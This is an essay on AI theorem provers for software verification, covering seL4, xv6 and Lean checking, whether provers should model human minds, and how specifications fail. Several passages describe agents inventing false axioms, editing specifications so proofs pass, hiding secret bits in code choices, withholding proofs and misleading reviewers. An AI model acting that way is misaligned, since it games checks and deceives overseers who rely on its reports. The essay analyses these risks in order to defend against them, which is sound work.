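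In the October results, Anthropic and Theorem also got around the difficulty in a way that Kleppmann did not discuss. They used existing tests instead of writing new specifications, and for zlib they used a public standard. This works very well for crashes, compression formats and most cryptographic algorithms. It helps much less with a new product, or with a property like "this partition learns nothing about that one", because nobody has already specified them.

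As proofs take less effort to produce, people may for a while favour theorems whose specifications take no effort to write. Keles says people used to ask how they could prove a given property, and now ask what they can prove about a given system. The answers will include many theorems stating that a program does not crash. A company that wants to know whether its login page keeps out impostors still has to ask the older question and work out what property to prove.

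## Whether a prover needs a model of minds

Keeping a prover from modelling minds might make it weaker, and the proof checker might make the restriction unnecessary.

The logic of a proof about software doesn't depend on people, but nobody seems to have built a strong software prover without training it on human text. Excluding that text adds fairly little safety to a system that only outputs proofs, and more to one that also writes the code.

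### Proving one invariant of seL4

One of seL4's invariants, `valid_objs`, rules out dangling pointers, which are references to memory that no longer holds the expected object. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, use a theorem about it as their running example. The operation `cap_swap` exchanges the capabilities in two slots, and the theorem is that this never creates a dangling pointer. Leaving out some detail, it reads:

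{`valid_objs` and `tcb_cap_valid c b` and `tcb_cap_valid c' a`} `cap_swap c a c' b` {`valid_objs`}

The first pair of braces holds what must be true before the swap, and the second what must be true afterwards. Capability c starts in slot a and c′ in slot b. The two extra conditions require each capability to be suitable for the slot it is about to enter.

The human proof has three steps. The first replaces `cap_swap` with its definition, a series of smaller operations that write the capabilities into their new slots. The second works backwards from the last write. For `valid_objs` to hold after that write, certain facts must hold before it, and an earlier lemma about writing to a slot supplies them. Isabelle repeats this until no goals remain, and the third step closes the proof.

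The system that He and colleagues built searches for such steps. A small language model receives only the current proof state (the known facts and the remaining goals) and proposes several next steps. Isabelle tries each one. If a step fails, the system may swap in a similar lemma or a different tactic. Other tools look for counterexamples and discard any goal that has become false. The system then continues from the most promising state, and if the search fails, it passes what remains to Isabelle's automatic proof finder.

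Nothing here refers to an agent. One of the capabilities may belong to an attacker's program, but the theorem holds whoever owns it and whatever they hope to gain. The same proof would still work if somebody replaced `valid_objs` with P, `cap_swap` with f and every other name in the project with an arbitrary symbol.

Finding an invariant is harder than using one, but it doesn't require people either. Suppose a counter starts at 0, every step adds 2, and the prover has to show that the counter never reaches 7. "The counter is not 7" is true at the start, but a step might not preserve it, because a counter at 5 would move to 7. The prover can use this failure to look for a property that excludes 5 and holds for every number the counter reaches. "The counter is even" works, since 0 is even, adding 2 keeps a number even, and 7 is odd. The invariants of seL4 are far more complicated, but a prover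 can use failed steps to guide its search for them in the same way.

### What today's provers learned from

A prover might need to train on human text to become good at proving, even if proving doesn't in principle require any knowledge of people. The strongest provers are language models, and their success can't show which parts of their training they relied on.

According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), even AlphaProof began as a pre-trained language model, which its developers tuned on mathematics, Lean and code. This Google DeepMind system, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, then practised by trial and error in Lean. Its reward was 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, so it contained no human opinion.

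Some provers have started with much less. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a randomly initialised model given only axioms. Minimo invents conjectures, tries to prove them and learns from the results. It aims for conjectures that are hard but still provable, so they get harder as it improves. This worked in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory, which are tiny domains compared with an operating system kernel.

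*Mathematical Reasoning via Self-supervised Skip-tree Training* (2020) describes language models trained on a library of formal mathematics. One of them generated the theorem that, for vectors, if b = a + c, then a = b − c. People had proved this inside many larger proofs but had never added it to the library's theorem database. The model produced this useful lemma without being trained on any English, although the library reflected what its human writers cared about.

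The most informative comparison comes from *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). AlphaGeometry2 combines a symbolic engine, which draws deductions from a diagram, with language models that suggest extra points to add. To make training data, the developers generated random diagrams and recorded what the engine could prove about them. They trained one model of about three billion parameters from scratch on these data, and another of about the same size first on public mathematical datasets and then on the same geometry data.

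The model with the mathematical background started ahead, but the two models had converged after 200 billion tokens and performed equally well on olympiad problems. Their suggested points differed slightly, so combining such models improved the system's results. The full system solved 42 of 50 problems, compared with 40.9 for the average gold medallist.

This suggests that human text mainly reduces the training needed when machines can produce unlimited examples. But the extra text and the test were both mathematical, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether knowing about people helps. Examples are also unusually easy to generate in geometry. *The Topological Dual of a Dataset* (2026) notes that the original AlphaGeometry's language model depended so closely on its special geometry language that another field might need as much training again. Returns from training also fell steeply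 in the second version, which solved 27 problems after 200 million tokens but needed more than 100 billion to solve 38.

By the end of 2025, a more general system was slightly better at geometry than the specialist. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that an agent built on a general language model solved 44 of the 50 problems, with far less geometry training than the specialist.

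Software lacks a comparable experiment. He et al. count only about 20,000 theorems and lemmas in the seL4 project, which is very few for training a model from scratch. A software prover without a model of minds would probably need to train on millions of machine-generated programs with theorems about them. Random programs are easy to generate, but they look nothing like a kernel, so training on them might not carry over to verifying one.

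General knowledge doesn't replace this kind of practice either. When He and colleagues gave the `cap_swap` theorem to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both models misused the tactic for working backwards or cited lemmas that don't exist. One theorem is weak evidence, and agents have improved since, but those models lacked experience with seL4's proofs.

### How knowledge of people could still get in

Training on formal material would remove the largest source of knowledge about people, but smaller ones would remain.

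| Route | What it could reveal | How designers could close it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training text | Almost anything people write about | Train only on formal material | Enormous amounts of machine-made data |
| Names | What each part is for and how engineers think about it | Replace names with arbitrary symbols | Relevant lemmas are harder to find |
| Comments and design documents | Purposes, priorities, sometimes individual people | Remove them | Invariants are harder to find |
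| Existing proofs | Engineers' habits | Have the prover invent its own exercises | Slower training |
| Feedback on its reasoning | What reviewers notice and approve of | Reward only what the checker accepts | Less human oversight |
| The attacker model | How people behave, if security depends on it | Redesign the system so that security doesn't | Sometimes impossible |

Names are useful to a prover because engineers choose them for a reason. For example, a prover can use the name "reply capability" to predict that lemmas about waiting threads will be relevant. *Passport* (2022) describes a system that used names to write better Coq proofs, and cites a study in which proof engineers renamed definitions in predictable and repetitive ways. Replacing every name would hide these habits, but it would also remove information about which lemmas are relevant.

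Even the wording of a theorem affects some provers. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) wrote 5 to 15 equivalent versions of each of 488 competition problems. With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 78.4% of one half of the set in the original wording and 71.1% in a randomly chosen rewording. The difference was only two percentage points on the other half. The prover also failed some problems in all 64 attempts at the original wording but solved them every time in another version.

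Such a prover has evidently learned something about how people usually phrase problems. This is much less than a model of minds, but it shows that human habits can affect a prover even when the mathematics stays the same. Splitting the attempts among several versions of a problem recovered most, and sometimes all, of the loss. Provers that choose one step at a time, like He and colleagues' system, depend less on the original wording because they work from the proof state, although proof states also contain names.

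When security depends on people's judgement, as on a login page, the attacker model is the hardest part of the specification to strip of information about people. Deleting the condition that describes when people are fooled would change the theorem, so designers would have to either withhold such specifications from the prover or accept that some of its work concerns people.

In large-scale proving, agents may also communicate in plain language, as the Claude agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem did in notes to one another. Agents restricted from modelling minds could presumably search by formal statement instead, but they would lose a convenient way of dividing the work.

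Arbital describes two ways to restrict how a system models minds. The first is to build a system that detects when one of its models is becoming a model of a mind and replaces it with an approved, simpler kind. This requires a reliable way to recognise models of minds, even partial ones. The second is to build a system that can't modify itself, uses a known algorithm and has carefully limited abilities. A prover trained on machine-made theorems is closer to the second design, although nobody knows the algorithm inside a trained neural network in much detail.

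### Accepting a proof from a stranger

The case against giving a prover a model of minds goes back to proof-carrying code. Necula and Lee (1996) proposed it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* as a way for a kernel to run programs from untrusted sources. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends each program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the program at full speed.

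In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each process has an entry made up of a tag and a data word. A supplied program may read both parts of its own entry, but may change the data word only if the tag is not 0.

Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if it is 0, and otherwise writes to the data word. A simple procedure works backwards through the instructions and produces the condition for safety:

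The tag is readable, and if the tag is not 0, the data word is writable.

The policy guarantees both parts, so the proof is easy. If the supplier deletes the test for 0, the condition becomes:

The tag is readable, and the data word is writable.

The second part is false when the tag is 0. If the rules of proof are sound, no proof of this condition exists, so the supplier cannot produce one, whatever its skill or intentions. If someone alters the program after the supplier sends it, the check fails unless the altered program still obeys the policy.

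Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Checking a proof took between one and three milliseconds. But their policy covered only safe use of memory, so a filter that selected the wrong messages could still pass. They also left caches and timing out of their model of the processor, as the seL4 team later did.

Within those limits, the kernel can check a proof without information about the supplier's motives. This is also true when the supplier is an AI prover, however much it has learned about people.

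### What checking leaves open

A small checker can determine whether a proof follows the rules, but not, by itself, whether the prover used only the permitted assumptions or proved the requested theorem. Lean's reference manual recommends extra precautions for proofs that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without proving it. Lean's logic has three standard ones. If a prover could add "0 = 1" to the list, it could prove anything, so people have to check which axioms the finished proof relies on.

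The statement also needs protection. Suppose a theorem requires a program's output to be "sorted", and the prover changes the definition so that every list counts as sorted. The theorem still reads the same, but it no longer shows that the output is in order. Someone therefore has to check that the definitions behind the statement, as well as its wording, have not changed.

Lean has a tool called comparator that checks a submitted proof against a statement people have written in a file the prover can't change. The tool builds the proof in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, because a Lean proof can contain code that runs during building. It compares the submitted statement and all its definitions with the original, and rejects any axiom that isn't on the permitted list. It can also pass the proof through several independently written checkers, so that a flaw in one matters only if the others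 share it.

This still depends on the soundness of Lean's logic, the comparison tool and the sandbox, and on people having written the right statement. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) leave the risk of a wrong statement with the human, and Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, considers a valid proof of a wrong statement worse than no proof.

Restricting a prover's ability to model minds would help with very few of these problems. Finding a flaw in a checker takes knowledge of software, which any good prover has. The prover needn't intend to cheat, since training that rewards accepted proofs will reward whatever gets a proof accepted. Knowledge of people matters more when a prover can choose notation that leads readers to misunderstand a theorem. If people settle the theorem's statement in advance, the prover can't do this.

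### The dispute over human models

Kumar and Garrabrant had a much wider range of AI systems in mind than provers. They illustrated their concern about audits with an AI that designs a city's transit system. If the AI has a lot of information about what convinces people, the fact that its plan is convincing is weaker evidence that the plan is good, because a plan that merely looks good may be easier to produce.

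Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about bugs. In a 2019 experiment at OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of the reward for a language model learning from human ratings, and also the sign of a term that kept its text natural. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which raters had instructions to score lowest. An AI with no information about human preferences would have been very unlikely to produce exactly what the raters least wanted. Kumar and Garrabrant added that an AI that cares about human values gives others something to threaten.

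Kumar and Garrabrant's remaining reasons concern what happens inside the AI. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. And because people pursue goals, an AI that predicts them might develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant thought this added only a little risk.

In a discussion two years later, Garrabrant emphasised monitoring instead. People might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about humans, but it could be far harder to tell whether an AI is modelling humans to help them or to manipulate them. A ban on all modelling of humans would therefore be easier to monitor.

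Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, agreed that modelling people makes manipulation easier, but thought the restriction gave up too much. An AI could pursue an enormous number of goals, and each bit of information about what people want rules out half of them. Keeping that information from an AI therefore limits how useful it can be. Developers would also have to forgo more useful systems, which Shah thought unlikely without strong global coordination or a single developer far ahead of everyone else.

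Shah's other objection was about oversight. People can judge an AI by its results alone or also comment on how it reached them. Comments on its reasoning reveal a good deal about the people who make them, so avoiding human models would mean giving up much of this feedback, even though the feedback might make AI considerably safer. Shah also doubted that an extremely capable AI with its own goals would stay ignorant of the people around it, because it would have reason to learn about them.

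Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, commented on Arbital that the idea seemed so unlikely to become relevant that it was not worth thinking about until more urgent problems ran out.

### A system that only outputs proofs

The transit example is much weaker when the output is a proof. A checker has no taste or patience to exploit, so knowledge of people doesn't help a prover get a bad proof accepted. A reversed reward would also do little harm, because the checker would reject the proofs of a prover that had learned to produce the worst ones possible.

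Concerns about what happens inside the AI remain, because a checker examines only the finished proof and can't detect whether the prover simulated a person along the way. How much this matters depends on whether a prover has any reason to simulate one, and the `cap_swap` theorem gives it none. The argument for monitoring is stronger here than in most applications, because a prover has so little legitimate need to model people that a monitor could treat any detailed model of a person as a warning. If the prover was trained on human text, however, ordinary names and comments might constantly trigger false alarms.

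Shah's point about usefulness is a weaker objection in this case, because the theorem supplies nearly all the information the prover needs about what people want.

Oversight of the reasoning is also less important, because the checker examines every step of the proof. But people would lose some control over how the system behaves while it searches. Provers such as the Claude agents run commands, read files and use a lot of computing power, none of which appears in the proof. People can watch for misbehaviour without using what they see as training feedback, and a sandbox limits what the prover can reach. These precautions seem more urgent than removing the prover's knowledge of people, but they could fail. A prover that escaped its sandbox would be less dangerous if it knew little about how to deceive people.

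### A system that also writes the code

When the same AI also writes the code, it can make choices that the specification leaves open. For example, a specification might require a program to return letters in order of date, with ties in either order. If ten dates have two letters each and the rest have one, the program can return any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, correct lists. The AI could write the program so that the choice of list transmits ten bits of a secret. A proof that the program sorts correctly would still be valid, and nobody could detect the secret from it.

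The seL4 team closed such gaps by fixing every choice that another partition could see, which works when people know what can be seen. For choices they overlook, or properties the model omits, such as timing, they have to rely on reading the code. Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about audits applies again here, because an AI that knows what reviewers look for could disguise a harmful choice as an ordinary optimisation. In these cases, the restriction adds protection that a proof checker can't provide.

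But ignorance of people also does more harm in writing code. Suppose the specification for a login page requires it to reject every wrong password and leaves the error message open. A mind-restricted author might choose separate messages for "wrong password" and "no such account". These are accurate and easy to understand, but they let a stranger find out who has an account by trying addresses. An author who understood attackers would use the same message in both cases. People could add this to the specification, but they would have to think of it first, and a large program contains thousands of such decisions.

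It may therefore be better to restrict only the prover and let people or an ordinary AI write the code. Optimisations like seL4's fast path are an exception. Even a restricted AI could write one, using the old code as its specification, as long as somebody checks for new timing leaks.

A drawback of separating the roles is that the prover, which may not change the code, has to stop whenever a bug blocks a proof and get somebody else to fix it. In the project on 123 libraries, Claude could fix such bugs immediately.

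## What happens when a proof attempt shows the specification is wrong

The seL4 team's two proofs of functional correctness led to nearly 600 changes in the specifications, and the verifiers relied on discussions with the kernel's designers. The team therefore could not follow the simplest version of the proposed division of labour, in which people hand over a specification once and wait for a proof. A machine prover would have had to tell people something each time a specification needed changing, and anything a prover tells people is a possible way of influencing them.

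### Nearly 600 changes to the specifications

The design proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Klein and colleagues attribute about half of these changes to bugs in the algorithms or the design, while the other half only made the proof easier. The abstract specification has 4,900 lines, so the team made about one change for every 16 lines.

Most of the algorithmic bugs arose because the kernel failed to check input from a user program, a side effect partway through an operation broke an invariant elsewhere, or the designers had assumed something that wasn't always true. Typos were also surprisingly common in the executable specification, although the team had tested it fairly well.

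The code proof mostly uncovered errors in the C code, 144 of them. For example, the interrupt controller on ARM processors returns the value 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one line of the code checked for null instead. None of these errors was deep, because the programmers had worked from a detailed specification that the team had already verified.

The code proof led to 78 more changes in the specifications. Of these, 44 made the proof easier and 34 recorded restrictions that users of the kernel needed to know about, such as the largest number that can identify an address space. The C code stores each identifier in a fixed number of bits, so it cannot satisfy a specification that sets no limit.

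Klein and colleagues write that being able to rearrange code in discussion with the designers was essential to finishing the verification in the time available. They explain that verifiers could see when moving a check would simplify a proof, but needed the designers to predict how the move would affect the kernel's speed. A speed test could have supplied some of that knowledge without the designers.

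Speed was a constraint. When the team later verified the fast path, they found a few unusual cases that the code handled wrongly. According to Klein and colleagues, the extra checks raised the time for a message from 224 processor cycles to 259, and further optimisation brought it down to 227. The verifiers could also help the programmers, as when invariants they had proved let a programmer shorten an optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

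The team had planned for this kind of exchange. In *Kernel Development for High Assurance*, Elphinstone, Klein and colleagues describe a process in which kernel developers and verifiers both work from a prototype in Haskell, a functional language. When the design proof revealed a bug, the team fixed it in the prototype. After the first proof was complete, programmers tried out changes in an experimental version of the kernel and added them to the main version only after talking to the verifiers.

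Nobody recorded how long people spent on these decisions. If each of the 578 changes had taken an hour, they would have taken about 3.6 person-months in total, nearly as much as the four months spent writing the abstract specification. With that time included, eliminating the human effort of proving would have made the verification of functional correctness 18 times faster instead of 34 times.

### Changing the kernel after the proof

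People also change a specification to make the software do something new. The team then has to verify the changed kernel, and the effort required depends much more on how many invariants the change affects than on how much code it adds.

| Change to seL4 | Time to design and build | Time to verify again |
|---|---|---|
| A call that combines a short series of existing calls | One day | Less than a person-week |
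| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | Not reported | About a person-year |

The combined call took little work because it was independent of the rest of the kernel. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces changed about 12% of the Haskell code and added another 37%. The existing invariants needed only small adjustments, but the new code needed many new ones.

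Adding reply capabilities changed under 5% of the code but broke existing invariants. Creating or deleting a capability is safe only when a long list of conditions holds, and the kernel had previously put tight restrictions on when either could happen. With reply capabilities, it happened whenever a program received or answered certain messages, so the team had to prove the conditions for many new paths through the code. Some of the conditions turned out to be false, so the team had to write special proofs or change an invariant, and each changed invariant needed a new proof for the whole kernel.

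### The critique of 1979

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, had predicted trouble of this kind. They argued that real programs need constant modification, and saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original. A proof might not even carry over to a program that differed in a single line. The specifications of real systems also "vary daily or hourly", they wrote, and could be very complicated. The payroll of the French railways, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill.

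The seL4 record contradicts the strongest form of De Millo and colleagues' argument. Once 11 person-years had gone into the proof, verifying the combined call took less than a week. But they were right that a small change can have a very large effect, as adding reply capabilities did.

In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) discusses this critique alongside the effort that reply capabilities required. He expects the critique to become much weaker if AI can keep proofs up to date as the code changes.

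In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small Unix kernel for students. They verified the compiled program, which is close to the worst case in De Millo and colleagues' argument, because changing one line of source code can move addresses and alter instructions throughout. Each time they changed the kernel, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours.

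Changing the specifications remained the slowest part of the work, because strengthening the specification of one system call could affect many other files. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich tried to prove what appears on the screen after a user types `echo hello world`, they found that their system call specifications were too weak in many places. They discovered these problems one at a time, and each round of revision took about an hour. AI has therefore done more to weaken the 1979 argument about changing programs than the one about changing specifications.

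De Millo and colleagues raised another objection that matters more for the division of labour. They argued that a proof that a program meets its specification is valuable only if people derived the two independently. If the program fails and somebody uses what they learned from the failure to adjust the specification, the two are no longer independent checks on each other. They considered such revisions a normal part of design and didn't want to forbid them.

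The 34 restrictions in seL4 came from the C code in this way. They did no harm because they documented a real limit for users. But if a sorting routine drops duplicates and the proof fails, somebody could weaken the specification so that it no longer counts duplicates. The proof would then succeed even though the routine was still wrong. Whoever approves a change to the specification therefore has to check it against the program's intended purpose rather than its current behaviour.

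The computer scientist Leslie Lamport answered the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later said the paper made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions about verification, partly because it attacked a view that only the most naive supporters of verification held.

A proof attempt can reveal a mistake only where the code and the specification disagree. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI-written code for FrodoKEM, a method of agreeing on secret keys. One routine always packed two bits into each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. Every proof succeeded, and only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the error.

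### What a prover could tell people

When a proof attempt does fail, the prover could send back anything from a single word to a long argument. Suppose a function should return the smallest number in an array, and its specification doesn't mention that an array may be empty. The prover could send any of these five messages:

| Message | In this example | What people learn | What the prover must understand about them |
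|---|---|---|---|
| Bare failure | "Not proved" | Something is wrong, or the proof is too hard | Nothing |
| Counterexample | The empty array | A case in which the code breaks the specification | Nothing |
| Unprovable goal | "Show that the array has more than 0 elements" | Where the proof got stuck | Nothing |
| Proposed change | "Require at least one element" | One way to make the proof succeed | What they are likely to accept |
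| Explanation | "No caller ever passes an empty array, so this does no harm" | Why the change is reasonable, if the explanation is true | What they know and what would convince them |

De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who is told only "NOT VERIFIED", changes the program, tries again and gets the same message. A bare failure report is unhelpful, and it also gives the prover influence because nobody can check it. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the prover searched for one. If people respond to failures by weakening the specification, a prover could obtain a weaker specification by withholding proofs. It would need only the information that failures lead to revisions. A prover that isn't good enough to find the proofs would have the same effect by accident. People can reduce this risk by giving the same theorem to a second prover before they change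 anything.

A counterexample provides more information and requires less trust, since anyone can run the function on an empty array and check the result. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error this way in the standard formal model of RISC-V processors, which was part of their trusted base. They could not finish a proof about page tables because the model allowed one processor to clear a page table entry and another to restore it by updating the entry without checking it. The model's developers agreed that this was a real error.

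Some apparent counterexamples are false alarms. A prover may find a state that satisfies an invariant and leads to one that violates it, even though the program could never reach the first state. People should therefore ask for a complete run from the start. If several inputs break the specification, the prover could hide information in its choice of which one to report. Asking for the first one in a fixed order would remove most of that freedom.

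In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which an AI agent reports one of four labels after each round to the program that runs it: the proof is complete, the budget has run out, the task needs splitting up, or an internal specification is false. The program checks every claim of success itself. It accepts that a specification is false only if the agent supplies a machine-checkable counterexample. Otherwise, it treats the task as one that needs splitting up.

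An agent finished a proof of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses, in 11.4 hours. People had supplied the contracts for the library's public functions, a collection of trusted facts and the order in which to prove things. The agent could not change the contracts, but it wrote all the internal specifications and corrected one of them after a counterexample showed that it was false.

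An unprovable goal shows where a proof got stuck. It can mislead readers because it depends on the route the prover took, and a badly chosen lemma can produce a false goal from a good specification. Readers also need to know the proof well enough to understand the goal. Still, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found failed proofs very useful. When they were unsure of a specification, they gave an agent a rough version, expecting it to fail, and used the places where it got stuck to find difficult cases they had missed.

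### Proposed changes and explanations

Letting the prover propose changes to the specification gives it more influence, because people may accept a change just to finish the proof. A proof checker can help by checking how the old specification, S, relates to the new one, S′. If the prover can show that S′ implies S, people lose no guarantee by accepting the change. If each implies the other, the change only rewords the specification. If S implies S′ but not the reverse, the new specification is weaker, and a person has to decide whether that matters. For example, requiring an array to have at least one element weakens the specification, because the theorem no longer covers empty arrays.

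*Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) uses the term "theory drift" for a series of edits that Isabelle accepts individually but that together change the task without anyone deciding to change it. Old assumptions can cause similar trouble after a deliberate design change. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes proofs about a garbage collector, a program that frees unused memory. Its developers extended the collector to support programs that can update existing objects, so older objects could now point to younger ones. An outdated assumption ruled out such pointers and had to be removed in a later audit.

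One remedy is to let the prover edit only the proof. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of having a language model repair 12 broken Isabelle proofs, with three runs for each proof. Isabelle accepted 144 of the results, but in six of these the model had changed text it was supposed to leave alone. When the model could edit only the proof, it produced 29 valid repairs in 36 runs and changed no protected text. When it could edit the whole file, it produced 31 valid repairs. The restriction therefore prevented few valid repairs, if any.

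Instructions alone are not enough to stop agents from inventing axioms. Sun and colleagues told an early version of their agent not to, but eleven of its proofs relied on invented axioms, ten of which were false. The same agent could not change the specification it was proving undetected, because a program compared the text after each of 451 rounds. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents also changed specifications to make proofs easier, until the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files.

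The prover has to be able to correct its own mistakes in internal specifications, so a ban on all changes to them would be too strict. *Specula* (2026) describes a system whose agents may revise an invariant only if they provide strong evidence that it was wrong or unnecessary. For a requirement specification, the prover could give the same kind of evidence to a person, who would decide whether to revise it.

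Explanations can teach people the most about what a specification should say. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent wrote a document setting out a problem and its proof. The person supervising the agent learned the correct specification by reading this document critically. A human expert, working separately, had not realised that one of the properties needed to be stated. But the document also lacked some definitions and contained wrong assumptions and a few logical errors. The agent had simulated peer reviews of its own work and still missed many of these flaws.

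An explanation also gives the prover the most influence over its readers. To explain well, it has to estimate what they already know and where they are likely to go wrong, and it could use the same knowledge to mislead them. A mind-restricted prover, which is limited in how it can model people, would presumably explain things badly. People could instead work out an explanation from a counterexample, or ask a separate system that isn't involved in the proving.

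Near the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent whether all the remaining tasks were finished, expecting it to say yes. It replied that one was not, because the theorem about recovering from crashes was empty. The theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every crash. An agent had already recorded this in a project document, but the document contained so many irrelevant details that neither researcher had read that far.

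### Sorting the seL4 changes by message

Nobody has classified the seL4 changes by what message would have been enough to prompt each one, so the following table is inferred from the published categories, not from a study of individual changes.

| Reason for the change | Number | Message that would probably have sufficed |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in an algorithm or the design | About 250 | Counterexample |
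| Restriction that users must know about | 34 | Unprovable goal |
| Easier proof | About 294 | Proposed change |

The counterexample for a missing check is a kernel call with a bad argument. For a broken invariant, it is a series of calls that breaks the invariant, and for a mistaken assumption, it is a run that reaches a state where the assumption is false. For the leaks the team found during the secrecy proof, it would have been a pair of runs. In each case the designers would still have had to choose a remedy, such as rejecting the bad argument or ignoring it, but they could have done so without advice from the prover.

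If the specification omits a restriction, the proof goal would be something like "show that this identifier is less than 2ⁿ", where n is the number of bits the code sets aside for it. People can see the limit from this goal, decide whether it is acceptable and, if so, add it to the specification.

Changes made to simplify the proofs are harder to judge. A proof that the old and new specifications are equivalent would show that a change preserved the meaning, and a speed test would measure any slowdown on a given machine. The seL4 designers presumably also knew things that neither would reveal, such as which parts of the kernel they planned to rewrite.

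A better prover might need far fewer of these changes. The seL4 verifiers rearranged code because an awkward proof could take them weeks, whereas an agent can write the longer proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little in xv6 apart from fixing bugs, although it was not designed for verification. The comparison is rough, because they proved different theorems about a different kernel. But it suggests that the largest group in the table, which would also give the prover the most influence, could shrink considerably.

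The xv6 project is also evidence against relying on short messages. On several tasks, the agents spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich concluded that they had not fully understood the problem themselves, so they stopped the agents, discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal. Three of the tasks took three attempts. For crash recovery, they had to insist that the specifications treat a group of disk writes as a single update. They worked this out by studying what the agents had tried, and would have learned much less from an "out of budget" label.

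## How specifications written by people go wrong, and whether AI can help write them

A failed proof draws attention to a mistake, but many errors in specifications let the proof succeed, so nobody has a reason to look again. Researchers who looked for such errors found them in well-known verified systems and in half of a set of 161 small specifications that people had written and reviewed with some care.

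AI has become good at writing short specifications. But to write one, an AI has to work out what people meant, and a mind-restricted AI is supposed to know very little about people.

### Four kinds of mistake

A property is too weak if a wrong program can satisfy it. *The Specification Spectrum*, a blog post about the difficulty of stating exactly what software should do, accidentally gives an example when it recommends testing a sorting routine against a general property instead of a few sample cases. The property is no stronger than the one-line sorting specification, so it would accept a routine that always returns an empty list, which the sample cases would catch.

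A precondition is a requirement on the input that the program may assume is met. If no input can meet it, the correctness theorem is true of every program and so guarantees nothing. Suppose a hotel's booking function requires the departure date to be later than the arrival date. Somebody adds a rule for day guests, whose two dates are the same, and joins the rules with "and" instead of "or". No booking can now meet the precondition, so even a function that loses every booking can be proved correct.

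A specification may also contain a false assumption about the environment. A program that saves a file in two steps might be correct only if the power never fails between them.

Finally, a specification can correctly define the wrong goal. Someone who wants the median of a list, its middle value, may specify the midrange, which is halfway between the smallest and largest values. For 1, 2 and 9, the median is 2 and the midrange is 5. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) includes this confusion in its catalogue of specification errors.

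Logic alone can show that no booking meets the precondition, or that an empty list satisfies the sorting property. But only someone who knows what sorting is for can tell that the empty list is wrong. Logic also can't show that power cuts happen or that somebody wanted the median.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The best-known search for such errors was in distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate and keep working if one crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, and ran the servers while repeating and reordering network messages and making disk operations fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others.

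They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success for any program if the prover had crashed |
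| Proved protocols | 0 | None |

The protocols are the rules the servers follow to keep their data consistent, and they are hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified systems, including protocol bugs, and found no protocol bugs. They counted 12 in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They caution against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger products with many users, but the proofs seem to have prevented the errors they covered.

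Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's algorithm, for example, depended on a reliable network, but its servers sent messages that could be lost or arrive twice. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one. When a Verdi server restarted and could not open its saved data, it continued as if there were none. A brief shortage of memory could therefore make it answer requests without the data it had saved before the crash.

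An attacker could have exploited one of these bugs. Verdi used line breaks to separate commands but did not check for line breaks inside the text a client sent, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. The proof did not cover this because the code that packed and unpacked the messages was unverified.

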